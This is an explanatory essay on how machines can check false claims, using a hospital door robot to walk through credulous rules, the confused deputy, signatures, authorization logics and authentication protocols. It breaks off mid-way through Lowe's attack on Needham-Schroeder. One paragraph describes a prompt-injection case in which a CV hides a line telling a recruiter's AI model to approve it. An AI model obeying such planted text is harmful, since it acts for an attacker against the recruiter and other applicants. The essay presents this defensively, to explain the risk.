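# Can a rule-following machine verify what it is told? A robot, a synthetic and the problem of false claims

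## The robot, the synthetic and the claim to be checked

Machines that follow rules often have to act on statements whose truth they cannot observe directly. A bank's computer receives a message that an account holder approves a payment. A controller in a water plant receives a report that a tank is half full. Each is a claim, meaning a statement about the speaker, permission or the world that a machine receives and may act on. Some claims are false because of lies, mistakes or broken sensors, and a machine that acts on a false claim can pay the wrong person or flood the plant while following its instructions exactly.

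Computer security has worked on this problem for decades, mostly by checking where messages come from. Philosophers discuss an older version under the name of testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the puzzle of what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word when speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. It also reports a reading of Kant on which people owe one another a presumption of trust, because constant suspicion sets an inappropriately high standard. That presumption may be right between people, but it is little help to someone designing a lock, because some of the visitors who most want to get in also have the most reason to lie.

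### One rule at one door

Suppose a robot guards a hospital's medicine store. It has a microphone, a motor that works the door, and a single rule: if a visitor says it is staff, open the door. One night a synthetic arrives. In this example, a synthetic is a machine that can pass for a human or for another machine. The synthetic says "I am staff", and the robot opens the door.

The robot receives only sound, which its software turns into text and compares with the phrase in the rule. The two match, so the program stores a value such as "visitor: staff", starts the motor and logs "staff member admitted, 02:14".

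Every instruction in this sequence ran correctly, as an engineer could confirm by stepping through the program line by line. Ordinary tests would not have exposed a problem either, because nurses say they are staff and get in, while lost visitors say they are lost and don't. The hospital wanted the door to open for staff, but it wrote a rule that opens the door when a certain message arrives, which has the same result as long as only staff send that message.

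The robot makes its error when it stores the claim, and the error remains after the visitor leaves. It had evidence that the visitor said it was staff, but it recorded that the visitor is staff, without noting that the visitor was the only source. A rule that turns "x said p" into "p" with no further condition is a credulous rule. In the morning the stock system reads the log and attributes the missing morphine to a member of staff. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* lists this among the three main forms of vulnerability in computer systems: careless or hostile agents giving bad instructions to "good but gullible programs". He adds that the trouble can cascade through several levels of gullible agents, as it does here from the robot at the door to the stock system.

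A credulous rule can be reasonable in the right setting. Lampson accepts that programs can be gullible inside a defence that keeps attackers out, and if the robot stood in a corridor that only staff could enter, its rule would be easy to implement and nearly harmless. Designers also face more pressure to let people in than to keep them out. A nurse who is shut out complains the same night, but nobody notices that a door admits too many people until somebody audits or attacks it. Lampson thinks the same is true of overly permissive access rules in general.

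### Four questions in one sentence

The rule lets one sentence settle four separate matters, and the door can fail on any of them.

Authentication means establishing which principal a message comes from. A principal is anyone or anything that can make a statement: a person, a program, a device, a key or a channel. If the synthetic imitates the night pharmacist's voice, the robot attributes the message to the wrong principal. Whether the visitor is human is a separate question. Many humans are not staff, and a hospital might well register a delivery machine as staff, which would make that machine's claim "I am staff" true.

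A cleaner comes to the door and says "I am staff". The voice is her own, she believes what she says, and it is true. The door opens, but it should have stayed shut because the hospital allows only pharmacists and nurses into the medicine store. This is a failure of authorization, the decision whether a given principal may have what it asks for. Whoever wrote the rule used "staff" as a stand-in for "people who may take medicines", but the term was too broad.

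A speaker is sincere when it believes what it says. A nurse whom the hospital dismissed that afternoon is insincere if she comes back for the drugs and says "I am staff". The robot may recognise her voice perfectly, but she is lying about her job rather than her identity.

A second nurse's contract ran out at midnight through a clerical slip. He has no idea. He says "I am staff" in good faith, and he is wrong. Here the missing step is verification, establishing whether the content of a claim is true. A perfect lie detector would stop the dismissed nurse and pass this one. It would also go wrong in the other direction, by stopping a nurse who mistakenly thinks the hospital has dismissed her and who, meaning to deceive, says something true. (For a synthetic, sincerity is harder to pin down, since people disagree about whether machines believe anything. The nearest practical test is whether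 its message agrees with its own records.)

Computer security has a standard model for the first two of these matters. In Lampson's description, a guard stands between requests and a valuable object. The guard uses authentication to answer "Who said that?" and authorization to answer who may do which operations on the object, and a log of its decisions lets people work out later what happened. The model does not separately address sincerity or truth. This matters less for the medicine store than it seems, because once the robot has established who the visitor is and can look up on a staff list what that person may do, it can ignore the sentence "I am staff". The list also deals with the dismissed nurse and the lapsed contract, provided that the personnel office keeps it up to date, though its entries are also claims. But a pharmacist with every right to be there may say "A patient on ward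 four needs this drug now", and the robot cannot use a staff list to check whether that is true.

A loftier rule would not remove this dependence. The best-known rules for robots are the three laws that Isaac Asimov stated in a story of March 1942 (*Laws of Robotics*, Encyclopedia of Science Fiction): a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. To apply any of these laws, the robot has to get facts from somewhere. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment in system design. He pointed out that such a robot must distinguish humans from robots, that whoever defines "human" for it can manipulate its behaviour, and that estimating harm takes judgment. In one of the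 novels, a human-looking robot confuses an ordinary robot and slows its reactions. In another, *The Naked Sun*, a detective observes that a robot could put poison in someone's food if it had no information that the substance was poison. Clarke also noted that an attacker could neutralise a robot security guard by ordering it to wait. A synthetic that sounds human could give that order at the medicine store.

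### The confused deputy

A machine can misuse its access even when nobody lies to it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for the general pattern, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into a form that a computer can run. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own file in a directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed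 the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none works. The compiler shouldn't reject files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. Rejecting anything in SYSX also fails, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. Rejecting the billing file by name leaves every other sensitive file exposed. The code was correct until the engineers granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to indicate which one applied to which file.

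The engineers first added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer a solution called the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing records has no capability for them to give. A door key is a rough everyday equivalent, and it has the weakness that a thief can use it too.

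The robot at the medicine store is a deputy in this sense. The lock responds to the robot, and the synthetic gets in on the robot's authority. But a deputy can be misused without being lied to. In the Tymshare case, the customer told the compiler nothing false, and the compiler could already use the customer's own authority, so better identification alone would not have saved the billing file. Suppose the hospital identifies every visitor reliably, and the cleaner asks the robot to fetch her a box from the store. If the lock checks only the robot's access, the robot can still bring her the box.

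The pattern has returned with AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email, code or payments. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve it. David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far and has no built-in division between its instructions and the material it is reading. This claim is stronger than Hardy's and leads to a different kind of remedy, limiting the damage. One proposal he favours is to give a model handling text from some party no more privileges than that party has.

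### What a digital signature adds

The standard technical answer to a false identity is a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains the usual procedure, which is easy to apply at the door. The hospital gives each member of staff a badge containing a private key, and the robot holds the corresponding public keys. To sign a message, the badge reduces it to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The robot hashes the message it receives and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If the check fails, either the message has changed since the badge signed it or the signature came from another key. Copying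 the pharmacist's voice doesn't give a synthetic the key.

A key does not identify its owner, however. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, warns that anyone with a mathematically consistent pair of keys can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The receiver therefore needs something that ties the public key to an identity, usually a certificate signed by an authority the receiver already trusts. CISA compares the certificate to a driver's licence, and stresses that the security of a signature depends almost entirely on how well its owner protects the private key. If the synthetic steals the badge, it can sign as the pharmacist. A more distant worry is that future quantum computers could break the signature schemes in the 2023 standard. The US government approved two standards for quantum-resistant schemes in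 August 2024.

According to NIST's short overview, *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It does not assure that the information is true. If the dismissed nurse has kept her badge, she can sign "I am staff" and the signature will pass, as will that of the nurse whose contract lapsed at midnight. The signature gives the robot good grounds for recording that the holder of a certain key said "I am staff", which is a much better version of "x said p". To conclude "p", the robot still needs some reason to rely on x about p.

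### What the evidence can establish

If the pharmacist and the synthetic produce exactly the same input, no rule that depends on that input alone can open the door for one and keep it shut for the other. A more intelligent robot would face the same limit, though it could look for further input. Theory can establish this limit, but judging how much it matters in practice requires other kinds of evidence, including how often anyone will try to get through the door.

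In experiments, testers send a system a set number of false claims and measure the rate at which it acts on them. That rate applies only to the system, instructions and attacks tested, and an attacker who can invent new approaches may succeed more often. Where an industry has introduced authentication, figures from before and after can indicate what it prevented, unless the attackers moved elsewhere.

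Incidents in deployed systems, such as takeovers of Instagram accounts, prove that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, with real defences in place, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Lampson observes that organisations keep most security failures quiet to avoid embarrassment, and that the experts and vendors who talk to the press about the public ones have good reason to exaggerate the cost. There are therefore probably more failures than the known cases, and the published damage is probably too high. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the false claims that machines correctly rejected, which hardly anyone reports.

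## Theory: what a rule may conclude from a message

In the early 1990s, researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed a logic that distinguishes the two statements the robot confused, "the visitor said it is staff" and "the visitor is staff", and makes each step between them explicit. They developed it so that servers on their network could work out who was making a request. A request to read a file might start with a person and pass through a workstation, its operating system and an accounting program before it reached the server that held the file.

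### Says, speaks for and controls

In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Lampson, Abadi and colleagues build the logic from principals and the statements they make. "A says s" means that principal A makes statement s, which can be a fact or a request. A request such as "read file foo" isn't obviously true or false, so Lampson and colleagues interpret it as "it would be a good thing to read file foo". The request "open" at the door can be read the same way.

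The statement s does not follow from "A says s" by logic alone. But if A says s, and A also says that s implies t, the logic does allow the conclusion that A says t. The robot can therefore work out what follows from a visitor's words without accepting any of them. Under this rule, "A says s" may hold when A never uttered s. Lampson and colleagues explain that it only means one can proceed as though A had.

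A person can't make a statement to a computer directly, but only through a channel such as a keyboard, a microphone, a network address or a cryptographic key. Channels are the only principals that can make statements to a computer directly. The theory can't establish whether a channel really carried a given statement, so it takes such facts as assumptions.

The second expression, "A speaks for B", means that if A says something, one can believe that B says it too. For example, a terminal speaks for the user sitting at it. This attributes A's statement to B but doesn't establish that the statement is true.

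Getting to a fact takes a third expression. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, define "A controls s" as shorthand for

(A says s) → s

where the arrow means "if … then". If A says s, then s holds. An access list for the door is a set of such formulas, one for each person whose request the robot should grant. The word "controls" is a little misleading when s is a fact about the world. A weather station that "controls" the statement "it is raining" has no power over the rain; the formula records that the receiver takes the station's word on the subject. For an ordinary speaker and an ordinary statement, the logic offers no proof of a formula like this. Somebody has to decide to write it down.

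Logicians differ over what "says" should mean. *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013) interprets it as belief. In its example, a guard protecting a printer must be convinced that the print server says a job may go ahead, which means that the server believes it may. This interpretation suits a print server, which has no reason to say one thing and believe another. At the medicine store, recording a visitor's message as the visitor's belief would be a mistake, because the visitor may be lying.

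### The door, line by line

The robot's original decision takes five lines. "Mic" is the microphone, considered as a channel.

| Line | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mic says "the visitor is staff" | Assumed: the sound arrived and the software transcribed it |
| 2 | Mic controls "the visitor is staff" | Assumed: this is the credulous rule |
| 3 | The visitor is staff | Follows from 1 and 2 |
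| 4 | If the visitor is staff, open | Assumed: the hospital's policy |
| 5 | Open | Follows from 3 and 4 |

The reasoning is valid, but line 2 is the problem. Lampson and colleagues say that a channel has integrity if the receiver knows who could be sending on it. A microphone in a corridor picks up anyone who speaks there, so accepting line 2 means trusting anyone who can reach the door to say truthfully whether they are staff.

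A fully general credulous rule, under which every speaker controls every statement, would be worse. The visitor could get the door opened by saying "open", without claiming to be staff. A visitor who contradicted itself would do more damage, because the contradiction would become a fact, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the door should open and that it should stay shut. Designers usually want the opposite property, which Abadi calls non-interference in *Calculi for Access Control*. Under non-interference, one principal's statements should not affect those of an unrelated principal.

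For the second version, suppose a pharmacist called Dana carries badge 17. "BadgeKey" is the channel of messages signed with the badge's private key. The personnel office has its own key, "OfficeKey". The chain runs from key to badge to person to permission, and is modeled on a derivation by Abadi and colleagues.

| Line | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OfficeKey speaks for the personnel office | Assumed: an engineer installed the key in the robot |
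| 2 | OfficeKey says (BadgeKey speaks for badge 17) | Assumed: the robot holds a signed certificate |
| 3 | The office says (BadgeKey speaks for badge 17) | Follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The office controls (BadgeKey speaks for badge 17) | Assumed: the robot trusts the office about keys |
| 5 | BadgeKey speaks for badge 17 | Follows from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | OfficeKey says (badge 17 speaks for Dana) | Assumed: a second signed certificate |
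| 7 | The office says (badge 17 speaks for Dana) | Follows from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | The office controls (badge 17 speaks for Dana) | Assumed: the robot trusts the office about badges |
| 9 | Badge 17 speaks for Dana | Follows from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | BadgeKey says open | Assumed: a signed request arrived |
| 11 | Badge 17 says open | Follows from 5 and 10 |
| 12 | Dana says open | Follows from 9 and 11 |
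| 13 | Dana controls open | Assumed: her entry on the access list |
| 14 | Open | Follows from 12 and 13 |

Seven of these lines are assumptions, compared with three in the first version, so authentication makes the hospital take more things on trust. But each assumption now concerns a particular key, badge, office or list entry that somebody can check or correct. (How the office checks that the key is in Dana's badge is a separate problem.) The sentence "I am staff" does not appear in the derivation. If the synthetic says "open" into the microphone, the robot can derive only "Mic says open", because nothing connects the microphone to a name on the list.

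The door can still admit the wrong visitor, but only if one of the assumptions is false. If the synthetic has stolen badge 17, line 8 is false, and so is line 9, which the robot derives from it. If the hospital dismisses Dana and nobody updates the access list, the robot will keep using line 13. The robot can't detect either problem by reasoning more carefully, but it can leave a better record. Lampson and colleagues propose writing the proof behind every decision into the audit trail. The original log gave no source for the word "staff", whereas one containing the proof would give an investigator seven assumptions to check.

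The calculus also leaves out time. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how a receiver comes to believe that a message is recent. If a synthetic recorded Dana's signed request last Tuesday and replayed it tonight, the request would still satisfy line 10, unless the robot had some other way to recognise an old message.

It also matters who may appoint a speaker. Lampson and colleagues adopt an axiom that lets any principal appoint its own: if A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. For a single person this adds little risk, since B could always ask A to make the statement. For a group it is dangerous. Suppose that the access list for the medicine store names a group, Pharmacists, and that every pharmacist speaks for the group. Dana, a pharmacist, says that the cleaner speaks for Pharmacists. Because Dana speaks for the group, the group says so too, and by the axiom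 the cleaner now speaks for Pharmacists. Dana has given the cleaner access to the medicine store without asking anyone. Lampson and colleagues concede in a footnote that the general axiom is too powerful for this reason. Abadi and colleagues do not adopt it, so a hospital that used their calculus would have to write down who may appoint whom as a speaker.

The same notation helps with the confused deputy. When the cleaner asks the robot to fetch her a box, the robot can send the lock either "open" or "the cleaner says open". The second message comes from a compound principal, "Robot quoting Cleaner", which the hospital can leave off the list while keeping the robot on it. A quotation is weak evidence, though. Lampson and colleagues point out that the quoter could be mistaken or lying about what the other party said. For stronger evidence, Abadi and colleagues have the person sign a certificate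 beforehand that names the machine as a delegate.

Abadi describes a practical use of this kind of logic in Grey, a system that replaces keys with mobile phones in part of Carnegie Mellon University. In his example, Jon wants to open room D208 and needs a proof that Mike says to open it. Jon's phone can't construct one, so it sends a request to Mike's phone, which works out several statements that would complete the proof. These include that Jon speaks for Mike's students and that Jon has Mike's permission for this door alone. Mike chooses the first, and the phones assemble the proof. His choice adds a new assumption, which he is entitled to make.

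### What a listener learns

A designer can also build the distinction into the way messages arrive. Gurevich and Neeman (2007), in *Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language*, do this in a language for writing access policies, DKAL for short. It has built-in "house rules" that apply to every principal. One of them covers what happens when somebody speaks:

if q says foo to p, then p knows that q said foo.

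The listener p does not learn foo from the message alone. Under a further rule, called TrustApplication, p knows foo if p knows that q said foo and that q is trusted on foo. If a designer leaves out the condition about trust, the rule becomes credulous.

The main example concerns Alice, who wants to download an article for work. An online shop, Chux, tells her that she may, but from this she learns only that Chux said so. She notices that a publisher, Best, owns the copyright. She trusts Best on who may download the article, but Best hasn't told her anything yet, so she contacts Best and learns that it trusts Chux to sell download rights. Alice's trust in Best includes permission to delegate, so she can now trust Chux on this matter. She therefore knows from Chux's original message that she may download the article, and Chux does not have to repeat or improve its claim.

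A second example separates authentication from the decisions that depend on it. Chux gives a discount to employees of a company called Fabricam, and uses a server, Crypto, to check signatures. Chux trusts Crypto on whether Fabricam said that Chris is an employee, and trusts Fabricam on whether that is true. Crypto therefore doesn't have to determine whether Chris is an employee, and Chux can change its discount policy without changing Crypto.

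When a trusted speaker passes on someone else's claim, a robot can end up trusting that other person too. Suppose the robot's rules let it trust a ward nurse on whether a patient needs a drug, but don't let her delegate that trust. A porter tells her that someone on ward four needs morphine, and her software automatically forwards this to the robot as her statement. Gurevich and Neeman prevent this problem by separating statements based on a speaker's own internal knowledge from statements based on what others told it. Trust without the right to delegate applies only to the first kind. This stops well-behaved software from presenting hearsay as the nurse's own knowledge, but it can't stop a nurse who presents a rumour as her own observation.

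"Knows" has a weaker meaning in DKAL than in ordinary English. If Best is wrong about the copyright, Alice will "know" something false, and no rule in the language prevents this. The rules determine what a principal may conclude given its trust, but whoever wrote the policy is responsible for whether that trust is accurate.

Gurevich and Neeman later simplified the language in *DKAL 2* (2009). They defined trust and proved the properties they had previously postulated, so trust no longer needed its own rules. In this family of languages, a shop that relies on a payment company can write its trust as an implication: if the company said that a customer paid for an order, then the customer paid. This has exactly the form of "controls". It also has the form of a credulous rule, except that it names one speaker and one subject. Security therefore depends on how broad a scope the designer chooses,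 which the logic does not determine.

A cautious designer could also have the receiver decide only whether a speaker has standing, meaning the entitlement to make claims about a given subject, and leave open whether the claim is true. Researchers applied this approach to AI agents in 2026. The ward nurse has standing to report what her patients need. The robot could record her report and ask for a second signature before releasing the morphine.

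### Languages that required sincerity

Some designers instead wrote honesty into the rules for speaking. In the 1990s, researchers designed agent communication languages so that programs by different developers could negotiate and exchange information. The French telephone company France Télécom developed one called Arcol. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its draft standard on Arcol, with slightly weaker conditions.

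Arcol has an action called "inform". A program may inform another of p only if it believes p, the receiver does not already believe p, and it intends the receiver to come to believe p. The receiver may assume that other programs make only sincere contributions. From "x informed me of p", it can therefore conclude only that x believes p, not that p is true. The nurse whose contract lapsed at midnight could meet Arcol's conditions for informing the robot that he was staff, although he no longer was. Arcol agents are also expected to believe each other, which lets the receiver accept p itself.

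These conditions made sense in user interfaces, where Arcol began, because a program there deals with one person it is meant to help. They suit a marketplace badly. At the end of a negotiation, an honest seller may want to confirm "so the price is $5", but it isn't allowed to inform the buyer of this because the buyer already believes it. The language also permits buyers to assume that a seller is sincere, which helps dishonest sellers.

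By 1998 critics were objecting that such a standard in effect assumes that agents can read each other's minds. A standard is useful only if somebody can test compliance, because when a transaction goes wrong the parties need to find out which program broke the rules. Suppose a program called Avi tells another, Bob, that it is raining. Avi complied only if it believed this. Most programs have no list in memory labelled "beliefs" where an inspector could look for the word "raining", and two programs with identical lists could still behave quite differently. Without an agreed criterion, anybody can attribute any belief to Avi, so its developer could establish compliance by adding a comment to the code saying that the program is correct.

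Access to the code helps if the standard defines belief in terms of the program's states. It might, for instance, define a program as believing p when p is true in every situation compatible with the contents of its memory. Compliance then becomes the mathematical question of whether the program can ever reach a state in which it informs another of p without believing p. If the program has a finite number of states, a checker can in principle go through them all, though there may be far too many in practice. No method can answer the question for every program, for the same reason that no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. A robot at a door also rarely has its visitor's source code or a way to confirm that the visitor is running it.

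The critics proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A winning bidder at an auction owes the price, whatever she privately intended. Similarly, a protocol can require a seller to answer requests for a price and to honour its quotes for a set period, and require a buyer who accepts a quote to pay. It can also include a public substitute for sincerity, by requiring the seller to quote everyone the same price within that period. An observer can check whether participants followed these rules by looking at a record of messages and payments, so developers can keep their code secret.

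The hospital could treat "I am staff" as a commitment, so that anyone who said it at the door would accept a penalty if it was false. The robot would not have to ask what the visitor believed. This might work fairly well for employees. But the hospital can only hold visitors to a commitment if it can find them again, so it would still need authentication. It would also discover the breach only after the morphine was gone.

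### One lie and three listeners

A robot might still try to protect itself by being more careful about what it accepts. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) provides a logic for tracing the effects of this caution. The logic distinguishes three cases that sound the same to the listener. A speaker who says p is lying if it believes p is false, bluffing if it is uncertain about p, and truthful if it believes p, even if p is false.

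The logic represents a listener's uncertainty as a set of situations the listener considers possible, and the listener believes whatever is true in all of them. Let p be "the visitor is staff", and suppose the robot considers two situations possible: the visitor is staff and believes it is staff, or the visitor is not staff and believes it is not. The visitor, a synthetic that is not staff, says p. A credulous listener discards every situation in which the speaker does not believe p. Only the first situation is left, so the robot now believes that the visitor is staff and was being truthful. Under van Ditmarsch's axiom for this, a credulous listener believes after a lie what it would have believed after a truthful statement of the same thing.

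The result depends on which situations the robot started with. It could also have started with a third, in which the visitor wrongly believes that it is staff, like the nurse with the lapsed contract. The listener's rule removes only situations in which the speaker doesn't believe p, so this one would remain. The robot would then conclude that the visitor believes p, but not that p is true. To conclude that p is true, the robot must also assume that visitors are right about their own employment.

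A sceptical listener, unlike the credulous one in the two earlier situations, accepts a statement only if it is consistent with what the listener already believes. The robot had no view about the visitor, so the lie is consistent with its beliefs, and a sceptical robot accepts it just as the credulous one did.

The credulous and sceptical robots respond differently when they already believe the opposite of what they are told. Suppose a visitor claims to be staff, but the robot believes from a staff list that the visitor is not. The credulous robot discards the only situation it still considered possible. Every statement is true in all of its remaining situations, because there are none, so it believes everything, including both that the visitor is staff and that the visitor is not. The sceptical robot keeps its belief that the visitor is not staff and leaves open whether the speaker was lying,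 bluffing or mistaken. van Ditmarsch adds a third listener, which ranks situations by plausibility and revises its beliefs to fit the latest statement, so it gives up the information from the list.

| Listener | No earlier view about the visitor | Already believes the visitor is not staff |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes the visitor is staff | Believes both, and everything else |
| Sceptical | Believes the visitor is staff | Still believes the visitor is not staff |
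| Revising | Believes the visitor is staff | Now believes the visitor is staff |

The revising listener avoids contradictions but is easy to defraud. Van Ditmarsch gives an example from the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she believes him, apologises for the computer's mistake and gives him $800.

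Scepticism would have saved the bank, but a sceptical listener rejects truths as readily as lies if they contradict what it already believes, so the order of messages matters. Suppose the synthetic arrives first and tells a sceptical robot that Dana left the hospital yesterday. The robot believes this because it has no information to the contrary. When Dana arrives and says she still works there, the robot rejects her statement.

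A listener with the right background knowledge can do better, as a number puzzle in the same paper illustrates. Anne and Bill each receive a natural number, counting from zero, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says "I know your number". This could be true only if she had 0, since Bill would then have to have 1. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, so he recognises the lie. Anne couldn't have been sure that he would, because for all she knew he had 1. He would then have thought that she might have 0 and believed her.

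In another version, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, which rules out her having 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne concludes that he must have 1 and sincerely announces that she knows his number. She is wrong, but her announcement lets Bill work out her number. If she had 4, she would have recognised his lie, so she must have 2. Bill now knows her number, so his earlier claim has become true.

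Bill can rely on his background knowledge because the rules of the puzzle are certain and both players know them. But most of the information a robot has about a visitor before the visitor speaks comes from earlier messages sent by others.

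## Theory: how a machine checks who is speaking

The derivation used to open the medicine store for Dana started from the assumption that a signed request had arrived from her badge. To justify that assumption, the robot needs an authentication protocol, a fixed sequence of messages by which one party shows another who it is. Suppose the hospital builds one from scratch and adds a part each time the synthetic gets in.

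### From a password to a certificate

The hospital starts by giving each member of staff a password. Dana says her name and password, and the robot compares them with a stored list. The synthetic can no longer get in by saying "I am staff" or by imitating Dana's voice. But Dana reveals her password every time she uses it, so a synthetic that leaves a recorder in the corridor will have it after one visit. Having a badge send the password in encrypted form would not help, because the synthetic could record the message and send it again without being able to read it. In this attack, called a replay, the robot decrypts the copied message and finds the right password.

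To stop replays, the robot has to ask for something different each time. In a challenge-and-response protocol, it sends the badge a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the badge signs the nonce together with the request to open. A recording of last Tuesday's answer contains last Tuesday's nonce, so the robot rejects it. As Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) explain in *A Logic of Authentication*, if you send someone a new number and then receive a message from them that depends on knowing it, their message must be more recent than yours. The nonce therefore provides the evidence of freshness that the "says" calculus lacks.

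The nonce has to come from a large range. If it had only four digits, a synthetic that had recorded Dana's answers to 1,000 different challenges could answer one new challenge in ten. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a new challenge is very unlikely to match a recorded one.

A challenge only works if both parties are present to exchange messages. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed another method for electronic mail, where the sender may be gone by the time the message arrives. The receiver keeps a register of the sender and time stamp of every recent message. It rejects a message that is already on the register or older than a set limit. The robot could check orders that nurses leave overnight this way, provided the clocks roughly agree.

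Even with replays blocked, the synthetic can claim to be Dana and sign the challenge with its own key. Certificates from the personnel office prevent this, because the synthetic's key has no certificate and the robot rejects it. An engineer also does not have to install every employee's key by hand, since the robot needs only the office's key.

The robot can rely on the certificates only if its copy of the office's key is genuine. Needham and Schroeder warn that an intruder who replaced the authority's key with its own could impersonate the authority. At the hospital, the synthetic could then certify itself as anyone. The authority may also have more power than it needs. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a working system in which trusting a certification authority means believing that its key speaks for any user or machine. The hospital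 can restrict the personnel office to statements about badges, but a corrupt clerk could still issue a badge in Dana's name.

### Stolen badges

If the synthetic steals Dana's badge, the signature is still correct and the certificate is still genuine, so the hospital needs revocation, a way to cancel a certificate before it expires. It could keep a list of every device that has stored the certificate and notify them all after a theft, but Lampson and colleagues point out that this fails if a device can't be reached. They prefer to give stored information a short lifetime, so each device must fetch it again from the source.

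The source then has to be both secure and constantly available, which is hard for one machine. Lampson and colleagues split the job between two. Suppose the personnel office signs one-year certificates on an offline computer, and an online server countersigns each valid certificate for ten minutes at a time. The robot requires both signatures. If Dana reports the theft at 14:00, the server stops countersigning, and the badge is useless by 14:10. If the synthetic takes over the server, it can keep the stolen badge working until the one-year certificate expires. It can't create a certificate for a new member of staff, because that would require the offline computer's signature.

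Shorter lifetimes leave a thief less time, but they also make the door more dependent on the server. If the network fails for more than ten minutes, the robot refuses everyone. Lampson and colleagues call this design "fail-secure" because the failure of an untrusted part may wrongly deny access but won't wrongly grant it. That rule is sensible for a file, but at a medicine store, shutting out a nurse at night could hurt a patient. The hospital would therefore probably also keep a metal key, which the synthetic could try to find.

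Expiry also depends on clocks. In Taos, every certificate is valid for a stated interval, and a conclusion holds only while all the certificates behind it are valid. Wobber and colleagues could tolerate clocks a minute apart, but they note that a machine whose clock is far behind may accept an expired certificate. A synthetic that had kept an old countersignature could therefore use a cancelled badge if it could set back the robot's clock.

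The office should keep cancelled keys, because an investigator may need one to check signatures in last month's log. Needham and Schroeder recommend keeping a record of old public keys and the dates they changed. No method of revocation helps before somebody notices the theft, so the synthetic can enter as Dana until she realizes her badge is gone.

### A flaw that lasted seventeen years

So far the synthetic has listened, replayed and stolen, but protocol designers usually assume a stronger opponent. Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They admitted that this view might seem extreme, but called it "the only safe one" for designing authentication protocols.

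Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, turned this intruder into a mathematical model. Their attacker can obtain any message that crosses the network. It is also a legitimate user, so it can start conversations with other users, and they can start them with it. It cannot break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public keys. In the hospital, a Dolev–Yao attacker could be a delivery machine with its own valid key and certificate.

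Such an attacker can defeat some protocols without breaking the encryption. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, adapted to the hospital, Dana sends the robot an encrypted secret with her name outside the encryption. The robot acknowledges the message by sending the secret back, encrypted for whoever the message names. The synthetic intercepts Dana's message and replaces her name with its own, so the robot encrypts the secret for the synthetic, which can then read it. Encrypting Dana's name along with the secret repairs the protocol, but also adding another layer of encryption around the secret makes it breakable again.

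Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol of 1978 had a similar flaw. It was meant to let two parties, A and B, confirm each other's identity. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from a server, and the other three authenticate the parties. Here A is Dana's badge, B is the robot, Na and Nb are the nonces they choose, and {…}Kb means "encrypted with B's public key", so only B can read it.

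| Message | Route | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana to robot | {Na, A}Kb |
| 2 | Robot to Dana | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 3 | Dana to robot | {Nb}Kb |

Only the robot can read message 1, so when Na comes back, Dana's badge concludes that the robot has replied. Only Dana's badge can read message 2, so when Nb comes back, the robot concludes that it is talking to Dana.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that the robot's conclusion is wrong. Suppose Dana's badge starts an ordinary conversation with the delivery machine, which is the synthetic (I, for intruder). The synthetic uses this conversation to run another with the robot, in which it pretends to be Dana.

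| Step | Route | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana to synthetic | {Na, A}Ki |
| 2 | Synthetic, posing as Dana, to robot | {Na, A}Kb |
| 3 | Robot to Dana, intercepted by the synthetic | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 4 | Synthetic to Dana | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 5 | Dana to synthetic | {Nb}Ki |
| 6 | Synthetic, posing as Dana, to robot | {Nb}Kb |

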